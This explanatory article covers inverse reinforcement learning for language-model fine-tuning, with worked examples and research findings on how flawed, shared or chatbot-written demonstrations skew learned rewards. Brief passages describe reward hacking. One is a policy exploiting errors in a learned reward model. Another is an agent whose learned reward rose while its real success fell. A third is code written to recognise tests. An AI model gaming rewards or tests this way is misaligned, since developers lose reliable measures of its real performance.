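# Learning reward functions from imperfect human demonstrations in language model fine-tuning

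## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function that would explain examples of behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives better behaviour a higher score. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well. Researchers first developed IRL for problems such as driving and robot control, and more recently have applied it to fine-tuning large language models, where the behaviour is text. In this setting, a demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that someone offers as an example of what the model should write. The demonstrator is the person, or sometimes the stronger model, that wrote the answer.

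Fine-tuning usually begins with demonstrations, so developers already collect them. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) argue in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that the usual method gets less out of them than it could. Training a model to reproduce expert answers does not produce an explicit objective that a developer could inspect, use to pick the best of several candidate answers, or train against. A reward function inferred from the same demonstrations would provide one. It is harder to say how good that reward can be when the demonstrations vary in quality, and the answer depends on what the inference assumes about the people who wrote them.

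### How a language model writes and learns

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Learning" may be a single token, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is more commonly split into "learn" and "-ing". At each step the model uses the prompt and the text so far to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3). The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the model extends "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue". If it gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "blue" 0.6, the continuation "is blue" has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

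Continuing the same multiplication through the last token gives the probability of any complete answer y to a prompt x. This probability is usually written π(y|x), and reinforcement-learning researchers call the whole rule π a policy. Every training method below moves probability from some answers to others.

A model acquires its first policy in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then trains the model to give high probability to the answers in a set of demonstrations, by minimising the average of −log π(y|x) over the prompts x and demonstrated answers y. In one example from Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, the prompt is about replying to a professor over a late assignment, and the demonstrated answer recommends a polite apology with a new deadline. SFT makes each token of that answer more probable.

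This is copying, in a fairly exact sense. Minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution of answers to the model's. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence between the demonstrators' distribution of answers and the model's is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A model that reduced it to zero would write every answer, careful or careless, exactly as often as the demonstrators do, because the loss has no term for quality.

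Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers to prompts. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, applies the same kind of gradient update to each sampled answer that SFT applies to a demonstration, multiplied by the answer's score. The model can therefore learn to give answers that no demonstrator wrote. But this requires a reward function, and for most writing tasks nobody has a formula for one. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision problem in which everything is specified except the reward.

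Preference-based training fills this gap with human comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback. After SFT, the model writes pairs of answers, and people mark the better one in each pair. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a given prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher. In Zeng and colleagues' late-assignment example, the losing answer is "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." Comparisons are also practical because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

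### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Imperfect demonstrations violate this assumption of optimality. Ng and Russell also noted that many reward functions fit any given behaviour (a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal), and they proposed choosing one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

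Learning a reward from demonstrations is useful when people can perform a task but can't specify its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes, distance from pedestrians and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but admitted they could not write down the weights. Showing a learner how to drive is easier, but a learner that only copies the steering fails when the traffic differs from the traffic in the demonstration.

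Their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats the search. The loop ends when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny margin. At that point, some mixture of the listed policies performs nearly as well as the expert under any weights, including the true ones.

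Abbeel and Ng said outright that their procedure need not recover the true reward. They also didn't require the expert to behave optimally, only to be trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". But the procedure guarantees performance only up to the expert's own level. In their grid-world tests, the expert followed a computed optimal policy, so those results provide little evidence about learning from a mediocre demonstrator.

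Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and a theory in which they always choose the best action has no room for a driver who takes one route on Monday and a slower one on Tuesday. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made room by treating behaviour as a matter of probability:

P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely. A route with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely, and a route with two more units is about 7.4 times as likely. The probability of a route grows exponentially with its reward, but worse routes are still sometimes taken.

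The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the demonstrated routes, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. From these, the researchers chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds no preference beyond what the features require. Fitting the distribution means finding the weights that give the recorded routes the highest probability.

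The demonstrators in their experiment were 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs logged more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a simple rule that picks the fastest road. These figures measure how well the model predicted the drivers' routes. Nobody graded the routes themselves, and a model could predict a driver's bad habits as well as the good ones.

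### The reference model and the KL penalty

A language model has strong habits before fine-tuning on any reward begins, and the form of the assumption that suits it starts from those habits. Developers fix a starting model, usually the product of SFT, as the reference model π_ref, and train the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers that the policy itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets the price, in reward, of each nat of straying from the reference.

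One reason for the penalty is that a learned reward model has errors, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint may find and exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives another reason, which would hold even if the reward were flawless. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among the top answers if several tie. A chatbot with only one answer per prompt would have lost most of the variety it gained in pre-training.

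With the penalty in place, the best policy has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and Z(x) again rescales the total to one. If we call the policy on the left π\*, solve the formula for r, and substitute the result into the objective, the objective for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability and β were 1, this would be Ziebart and colleagues' formula with answers in place of routes.

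So far the reward comes first and the policy follows. IRL reverses the direction by supposing that the demonstrators already write as the best policy would for some unknown reward, and then looking for the reward that makes their answers most probable. (If nothing restricts the reward, the policy that comes out is the one that SFT would have reached.) Rearranging the formula gives the reward directly:

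r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model writes answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, while the demonstrators write each 50% of the time. With β = 1, A's reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, and B's is ln(0.5/0.8), or about −0.47, up to a shared constant. A's reward is therefore higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

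That can look odd at first, because A and B are equally common in the data. The reward, though, measures how far the demonstrators depart from the reference model, and they write A two and a half times as often as it does. To run the sum forwards, give A a reward of 1.39 and B a reward of 0, and compare three policies:

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
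| Leave the reference unchanged (A 20%) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Match the demonstrators (A 50%) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Always write A | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.22 |

A model that matches the demonstrators scores best, as the formula requires. If the reference model had also written A half the time, the same demonstrations would have implied no reward gap. The gap also depends on β, and doubles at β = 2.

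The table sets B's reward at 0, where the formula gave −0.47 plus a constant. This change doesn't affect the policy, because adding the same number to every answer's score for one prompt multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a constant for each prompt, since both lead to the same best policy. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean that the first answer is better.

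The Bradley-Terry formula, the standard model of preference data, also depends only on the gap between rewards. Under this model, a labeller prefers A to B with probability exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))], so if r(A) exceeds r(B) by ln 4, the labeller prefers A four times out of five.

### What the inference assumes about the demonstrator

Inferring rewards from frequencies is valid only if the demonstrators depart from the reference model because the answers they favour are better. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour. The maximum-entropy version allows for occasional mistakes that become rarer as the loss of reward grows, but not for a demonstrator who is wrong in a consistent direction. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that real data often come from several imperfect demonstrators of unequal skill,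 and that maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give frequent behaviour a higher reward even when it is not the best.

Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe, which closely fits the worked example. Let A be the misconception and B the correct answer. The reference model is right 80% of the time and the demonstrators are right half the time so, as before, A's reward is higher by ln 4. More demonstrations from the same population would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Training on the reward can then make the model wrong more often than the demonstrators. If a developer keeps the inferred scores but halves β to 0.5 in the reinforcement-learning step, A's factor rises from 4 to 16, and the best policy states the misconception 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it had copied the demonstrators perfectly.

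## What changes when the learner is a language model?

Researchers usually describe an IRL problem as a Markov decision process. The learner is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state, and the reward function scores the action. For a driver, the state is the surrounding traffic and the action might be a lane change. Sun and van der Schaar describe text in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the process stops when the model produces a token that ends the answer. The description fits, but text differs from driving in several ways that affect what anyone can infer from demonstrations, and some of these differences make inference easier.

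### The next state is certain

When a language model adds "blue" to "The color of the sky is", the only possible next state is the old text with "blue" on the end. By contrast, nobody can say exactly where a cup will stop when a robot pushes it. Sun and van der Schaar's comparison of reinforcement-learning tasks lists the rules for reaching the next state as known in board games and text generation, but unknown in Atari games, StarCraft and robotics.

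This helps because IRL compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the learner's. Abbeel and Ng had to test a new driving policy for each candidate reward, which requires a road or a simulator. With a language model, the developer only has to run the model on a prompt. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, point out that the learner can try out its own responses during training because it has access to the transitions for text. This is true even though the fixed file of demonstrations and the absence of an annotator make the problem look offline, meaning that the learner can't try anything out.

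SFT makes no use of this access. It trains the model to continue text that demonstrators wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. If an answer goes wrong in its second sentence, there may be no demonstration of how to carry on from there. On-policy samples, which are answers the model writes during its own training, contain these situations, and a learned reward can score them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the learner doesn't have to learn how its environment behaves. The demonstrations compared with the model's samples are still a fixed set, though, and don't show how a demonstrator would have recovered from the model's bad opening.

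### One choice or a chain of choices

People and reward models usually score a finished answer, so there are two ways to describe what the model did. The first, called a contextual bandit, treats the whole answer as a single action chosen from all possible answers to the prompt. The second treats the answer as a sequence of token choices, with zero reward until the last one. The formulas for r(x, y) in the previous section use the first description.

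That view is simple, but it gives no feedback on individual tokens, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual implementation, which computes one score for the answer and applies it to every token. If a good answer contains one wrong date, training makes that date more probable along with the rest of the answer.

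Whole-answer scores can't say which token deserved the credit. Suppose a prompt ends with "The color of the sky" and two possible answers are "is blue", worth 1 in total, and "is grey", worth 0. Here are two sets of token rewards that fit those totals:

| Answer | First set | Second set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| is blue | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| is grey | 1, then −1 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

The first set gives the credit for "is blue" to "is", and the second gives it to "blue". No number of whole-answer scores could separate them. (The totals match because language-model work rarely discounts later rewards. If each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9, then 0 followed by 1 would be worth only 0.9.)

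The two sets also lead to the same best policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, build on a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, who proved that the best policy stays the same when the reward for each action changes by

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for any function Φ of the state. To turn the first set into the second, let Φ be −1 after "is" and 0 everywhere else. The reward for "is" becomes 1 − 1 = 0, and the reward for "blue" becomes 0 + 1 = 1. Along any answer the changes cancel, apart from a constant that all answers to the prompt share.

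One way to get a single set of token scores is to apply the earlier log-ratio formula to each token, scoring it by β log(π/π_ref) given the text so far. In an example with β = 1, the reference model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" 0.6, and every answer except "is blue" is worth 0. The best policy raises "is" to about 0.95 and "blue" to about 0.80, so the token scores are 0.05 and 0.29. Both columns of the table give these same scores. The scores usefully show where the policy departed from the reference model, but they don't measure what anyone valued in each word.

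Token scores of this kind can still locate mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. One was correct, and in the other they had changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one. The token scores differed mainly at the altered words. The example was hand-picked, and the model was trained on preferences rather than demonstrations.

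### The learner already knows how to write

A language model starts from pre-training, whereas a robot may start from random movements. The reward inferred for a language model is relative to what that model already does, so it doesn't transfer cleanly to another model. In the earlier example, answer A's reward was higher by ln 4. If a developer applies those scores, with the same β, to a second model that already writes A half the time, as the demonstrators did, the best policy writes A 80% of the time. It overshoots because the reward included a correction for the first model writing A too rarely, and the second model doesn't need that correction.

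Kim and colleagues instead suggest using the pretrained model as a baseline policy for language models. They first find all rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount, then pick the one that puts the demonstrators' average performance furthest above the baseline's. This choice of baseline makes sense if, as they assume, the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators. But a capable model may already write better answers than a hurried annotator, and the method would then look for a reward that favours the annotator's answers over better ones.

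The fitting process does not reveal whether a model has copied careless answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is the best policy for some token-level reward, so a reward can be derived from a model that has copied careless answers as easily as from one that copied careful answers.

### No state comes round twice

Classical methods rely heavily on counting. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time it spends taking each action in each state, usually with more weight on early steps. Kim and colleagues estimate it by adding up the weighted visits in recorded behaviour. One of their test environments, a grid of 400 squares with five possible actions, has 2,000 state-action combinations. They recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps for each demonstrator, or 4,000 visits, so many combinations came up repeatedly.

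Text rarely repeats, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prompt has more than 16 billion possible two-token continuations. Each piece of text can also be reached in only one way. Sun and van der Schaar's *InverseRLignment* shows that the occupancy measure therefore reduces to the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Visit counts thus add no information beyond the answer probabilities, which are also hard to estimate because many datasets have only one demonstration per prompt. Taken literally, such a dataset implies that the demonstrator gives the same answer to a prompt 100% of the time. The log-ratio formula then gives every other answer a reward of minus infinity, including one that differs only by a comma.

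The neural network has to generalise from the demonstrations by treating similar prompts and answers alike. Abbeel and Ng's method generalised too, but it used features that people had written and could inspect. A language-model reward model learns its own features, and the demonstrations don't guarantee that these features track correctness rather than, say, length or the demonstrator's writing style.

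Errors also average out differently when the learner is a language model. If a taxi driver makes an odd turn at a busy junction, the many other turns recorded there can outweigh it. But if an annotator writes a bad answer to a prompt that nobody else answered, only answers to other prompts can outweigh it, and how much they do depends on which prompts the network treats as similar.

### Demonstrations leave out the reasoning

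Many language models now write a reasoning trace (intermediate working) before they answer. Human demonstrations normally pair a prompt with a finished answer and leave out the false starts, so they give the model no reasoning trace to copy.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain why this breaks the likelihood calculation behind SFT. If z stands for a reasoning trace, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

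π(y|x) = Σ π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible trace. Suppose there were only two. The model writes the first 90% of the time, and it leads to the demonstrated answer with probability 0.1. The model writes the second 10% of the time, and it leads there with probability 0.9. The total is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and half of it comes from a trace that the model seldom writes. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more than 10^510 traces of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum. Sampling a few traces gives an estimate, but a small sample will tend to miss the rare ones that matter.

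IRL avoids the sum if the reward depends only on the prompt and the final answer. All traces that end in the same answer then have their probability multiplied by the same factor, exp(r/β), so the factor comes outside the sum and the earlier formula for the best policy still holds for answers. To make the demonstrations more probable, the algorithm adjusts the reward in the direction

(1/β) × [average gradient of r on demonstrated answers − average gradient of r on the policy's answers]

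which raises the scores of the first group relative to the second. Both averages need only samples. The model reasons and answers, and the algorithm scores the answer without looking at the trace. This is exact only if the policy is already the best one for the current reward. In practice Cai and colleagues alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, which approximates it.

They tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four whole numbers to make 24. The demonstrations were expert answers without reasoning, and they marked the model's answers with an exact check. All the methods below started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and allowed up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning.

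| Training method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Reward traces that make the expert answer more probable | 2.2% |
| SFT on reasoning that the model invented for each expert answer | 12.5% |
| SFT on the expert answers alone | 40.7% |
| IRL from the expert answers | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the exact check as the reward | 57.7% |

Cai and colleagues suspect that the second and third methods failed because the untrained model was too weak to produce useful reasoning. Allowing more tokens for reasoning did not improve the SFT model's score, which stayed at 40.7%. The IRL model's score rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. In its traces, it tried a combination, found the result too high and backtracked, which none of the demonstrations did. The experiment used only expert answers, so it does not cover flawed demonstrations. A reward that depends only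 on the final answer also gives the same score to sound reasoning and a lucky guess when both reach the correct answer.

When demonstrators record their reasoning, a reward can cover that as well. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert traces to learn rewards at several levels of detail, from sparse to dense. *rePIRL* (2026) also learns rewards for individual steps. It needs neither reward labels nor access to the expert's policy, so the expert could in principle be a person. However, recording a person's reasoning is harder than saving a model's.

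### There is no score to check against

Atari games display a score, so a researcher can infer a reward from someone's play, train a policy on that reward, and check whether the score goes up. Kim and colleagues could run a similar check in their grid because they knew the optimal route from every square. They could calculate how far the policy from each recovered reward fell short of optimal.

Most writing has no such reference point. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, since a verifier can check a final answer or run some tests. For poetry, Cai and colleagues used GPT-5, another language model, to judge prompt adherence and literary quality. Their 7-billion-parameter IRL model beat the expert's poem in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for SFT. This large gap depends on how GPT-5 judges poetry as well as on the poems. Researchers have other substitutes for a true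 score, each with its own errors.

### Agents bring back some of the classical setting

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the reply and decides what to do next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary preference-based training as a degenerate decision process that ends after one step. An agent, by contrast, takes many steps and sees only part of the state of the world. A demonstration for an agent is a trajectory, the full record of actions and replies from one attempt at a task.

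When a language model acts as an agent, the next state is no longer certain. A calculator's reply is predictable, but a website may have changed since yesterday. To collect on-policy samples, a developer needs a working environment or a simulator, much as Abbeel and Ng needed for driving. Beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best, is also harder to use. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, writes that it works for mathematical reasoning but is impractical for agents, because nobody can list the environment's possible replies in advance.

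States can also repeat. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, Choudhury ran the agent several times on each task and averaged the results over visits to the same state. Repetition is harder to find in open-ended work. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses 296 trajectories, totalling 1,047 steps, in which GPT-4o used software tools. To make states repeat, it reduces each one to the task's domain, a rough measure of progress and whether the agent has already called a tool. This discards nearly all of the text, and the remaining 30 states and 36 actions still give only about one step per state-action pair. The reward came from the benchmark's measure of progress and did not have to be learned.

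Agents often have a true score as well. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives the example of a software task in which a verifier runs tests on the agent's final code. Choudhury's experiments show why this is valuable. In one run, an agent trained against a learned reward model kept earning higher rewards on validation data while its actual success rate in ALFWorld fell from 82% to 70%. Without the game's own success signal, the run would have looked like steady improvement. (That reward model learned from the outcomes of games, not from demonstrations.)

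Choudhury also learned a reward from demonstrations alone. The method, InversePRM, trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after action a in state s. The reward for a single action is then the drop in that total from one step to the next:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Training adjusts Q so that this difference is high for the demonstrator's steps and low for the learner's. The learner then plays the game, favouring actions with high Q, and the cycle repeats.

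The demonstrator was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on feedback from GPT-4o, and it solved 91.0% of the test games. SFT on 10,000 of its demonstrations produced a 3-billion-parameter agent that solved 63.4%. InversePRM reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. The same small model, trained on the game's true success signal without demonstrations, reached 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two. The learned reward was therefore about as useful as the real one. InversePRM's advantage over SFT is harder to interpret, because the InversePRM agent practised in the game and the SFT agent did not. Choudhury credits that practice with teaching the agent to recover from its own mistakes. Because the demonstrator was so strong, the experiment also provides little evidence about learning from poor demonstrators.

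Other work learns more from trajectories without building a separate reward model. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) observes that an agent that only copies an expert's action doesn't learn why that action was better than the alternatives. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) supplies alternatives by pairing the expert's action at each state with a plausible mistake and training the agent to prefer the expert's. On a retail customer service test, this raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 21.7% with SFT to 41.4%, matching reinforcement learning with the same starting model. The method assumes the expert's action is better in every pair, so if the expert made a mistake, the agent learns to prefer the mistake.

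## How are human demonstrations imperfect?

A demonstrator's wrong answer may be a one-time slip or a consistent mistake that most other demonstrators also make. This difference can affect a learned reward more than the number of mistakes does. Suppose people answer a question correctly 45% of the time, and the reference model gives every possible answer the same probability. If the other 55% splits evenly among eleven wrong answers, each gets 5%. The correct answer is then nine times as common as each wrong answer, and with β = 1 its reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.20. But if everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common one and gets the highest reward.

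Reinforcement learning can exaggerate either pattern. A perfect copy of the demonstrators would be right 45% of the time whether their mistakes scatter or coincide. If the developer halves β for reinforcement learning, as in the earlier misconception example, the optimal policy is right 88% of the time when the mistakes scatter and 40% when they coincide.

### Slips and shared mistakes

Some errors in human demonstrations are easy to spot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the demonstrations that about 40 contractors wrote for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The shortest answer to a customer's prompt was zero tokens long, so someone apparently submitted a blank answer.

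Less obvious mistakes are easier to count in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, because an expert can run a query and check whether the result answers the question. Text-to-SQL benchmarks pair an English question with a query written by a person, just as a demonstration would. Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of these benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. A language-model agent ran test queries and flagged suspicious examples. Human SQL experts then decided whether each flagged example was wrong and searched the same databases for repeats of the errors. Separately, *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a 15-day re-annotation of BIRD's development set, and a team at the company Arcwise had earlier checked a subset.

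| Who checked | Examples checked | Examples with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Arcwise, BIRD subset | 498 | 161 (32%) |
| Jin and Zhu, same subset | 498 | 263 (53%) |
| Jin and Zhu, random sample of BIRD | 100 | 48 (48%) |
| *MCI-SQL*, BIRD development set | 1,534 | 412 (27%) |
| Jin and Zhu, Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 76 (63%) |

The rates differ partly because auditors look for different things. Jin and Zhu count an example as faulty if its question is ambiguous, which is hardly the query writer's fault. But in their random sample, 41 of the 100 queries themselves needed changing.

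Many of these errors repeat. In a database of California schools, annotators had marked the column that distinguishes schools from school districts as not useful, and five queries about schools then left it out. In five of the 100 randomly sampled examples, the annotators forgot the keyword DISTINCT, which makes a query count each item only once. *SALUS* (2026) lists 134 incorrect queries in a version of BIRD, including one that returns a single bank account when several meet the condition.

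Ordinary review catches careless errors better than shared misunderstandings. BIRD's developers had two annotators work independently and then had an expert review the result, but two people with the same misunderstanding will agree. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of examples in a first round of checks and only 5% in a second, yet Jin and Zhu still found problems in 63% of the examples they examined. Reviewers who share the writers' misunderstandings stop finding errors while many remain.

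Comparing the human answer with a model's answer helps find faults, but it can also miss them when the two answers agree. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 faulty examples in the older Spider benchmark. The benchmark had marked the model's answer wrong in 183 of them and right in the other 62, so checking only the disagreements would have missed a quarter of the faults.

Fine-tuned models may also pick up annotators' habits. The accuracy of one such model, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52% on the random sample after Jin and Zhu corrected the sample. Two of its answers were now marked wrong because it had left out DISTINCT in the same places as the annotators. Two cases are too few to establish that the model learned this habit from its training data, but scoring against the uncorrected answers would have counted the shared mistake as correct.

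### Differences in skill and knowledge

Some people write better answers than others, so developers have tried to select the better writers. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly by having them write answers to sensitive prompts. They graded these answers on a seven-point scale and looked for an average of about 6. The contractors who passed supplied most of a training set of 12,725 prompts with answers, and wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves.

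Selecting demonstrations does not remove the variation in their quality. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes 27,540 demonstrations from commercial vendors and reports that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model. Even proficient annotators' work varied considerably, and a model trained by SFT learned to imitate the worst of it as well as the best. The report also argues that the skill of the best annotators limits what such a model can do. But when Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often as good.

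Annotators' skill also depends on the subject. BIRD covers 37 domains, and someone who writes excellent SQL may know little about motor racing. In Formula 1 results, "+1 Lap" means the driver finished one lap behind the leader, but annotators thought it meant the driver had not finished, which made at least five queries wrong. Others treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten. Gaps in subject knowledge affected 28 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples, far fewer than the 152 in which the annotator misunderstood the database.

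Specialists are a particular problem for a method that pools everyone's answers. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case with five programmed demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools and wrote a dummy call in place of the others. For each tool, one demonstrator was right and four were wrong. The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to fit a maximum-entropy reward to the combined data. This reward scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one only 32.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a reward that gives every answer the same score.

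Adding demonstrators doesn't necessarily help when each knows only a different part of the task. In a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, Kim and colleagues measured error as how far the truly best policy fell short of the best policy under the recovered reward, so zero was ideal. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, the maximum-entropy method's error fell from 0.594 with one demonstrator to 0.330 with twenty. When each knew a single different shortcut, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, even though together they knew every shortcut. These demonstrators were programs whose gaps in knowledge were known and more orderly than people's.

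### Answers that aim at something else

A demonstrator may also cheat by giving an answer that satisfies whoever or whatever is checking it without doing what the prompt asked. For example, a programmer might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. Deliberate cheating is hard to count because a successful cheat looks like a good answer. Quality filters that use the same check also miss it.

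Some demonstrations serve a goal other than answering the question well. Seven of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow queries remove quotation marks, which the benchmark's automatic grader requires but the questions never mention. A reward learned from such queries would favour this unrequested step. On Reddit, witty or sarcastic replies often get more votes than informative ones, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) picked the Reddit examples for *LIMA* by hand instead of relying on vote counts. People who write joking replies want to entertain, but inverse reinforcement learning would treat those replies as attempts to be helpful.

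### Answers from an undeclared model

People paid to write demonstrations may use a chatbot to write them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To detect machine writing, they trained a classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries, 128 human summaries from an earlier study and the original abstracts.

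The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%, 95% confidence interval 31% to 61%) a better than even chance of being synthetic, and 15 (33%, interval 20% to 45%) a chance above 98%. Keystroke records supported the result. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five human. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the task partly because chatbots do it easily. But workers writing demonstrations can use a chatbot at least as easily, because they already have a prompt to paste.

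More recent evidence suggests that crowd workers have continued to use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed model-written answers, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. These 44 relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, so some will have missed cases and others may have accused honest workers. Six of them kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. The survey did not measure how many answers were model-written, but the paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using a language model for open-ended questions.

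Meta's comparison of 180 examples suggests that model-written answers are not always worse than human ones. They still cause trouble for IRL, because a hundred workers who use the same chatbot are effectively one demonstrator, and the chatbot's mistakes will look like a consensus among them.

If the chatbot resembles the reference model, its answers also weaken the evidence of what people want. In the earlier example, the reference model wrote answer A 20% of the time and the demonstrators wrote it 50% of the time, which implied a reward gap of 1.39. If half of those demonstrations had secretly come from the reference model, A would appear only 35% of the time and the gap would shrink to 0.77. If all of them had come from it, the inferred reward would be the same for both answers.

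### What flawed demonstrations do to SFT

Most experiments on demonstration quality use SFT, which copies the flaws directly. Two influential results from 2023 favoured small, carefully made datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 answers themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing collection. Human judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples. Meta likewise set aside millions of examples from other sources and got better results using demonstrations from its own vendors.

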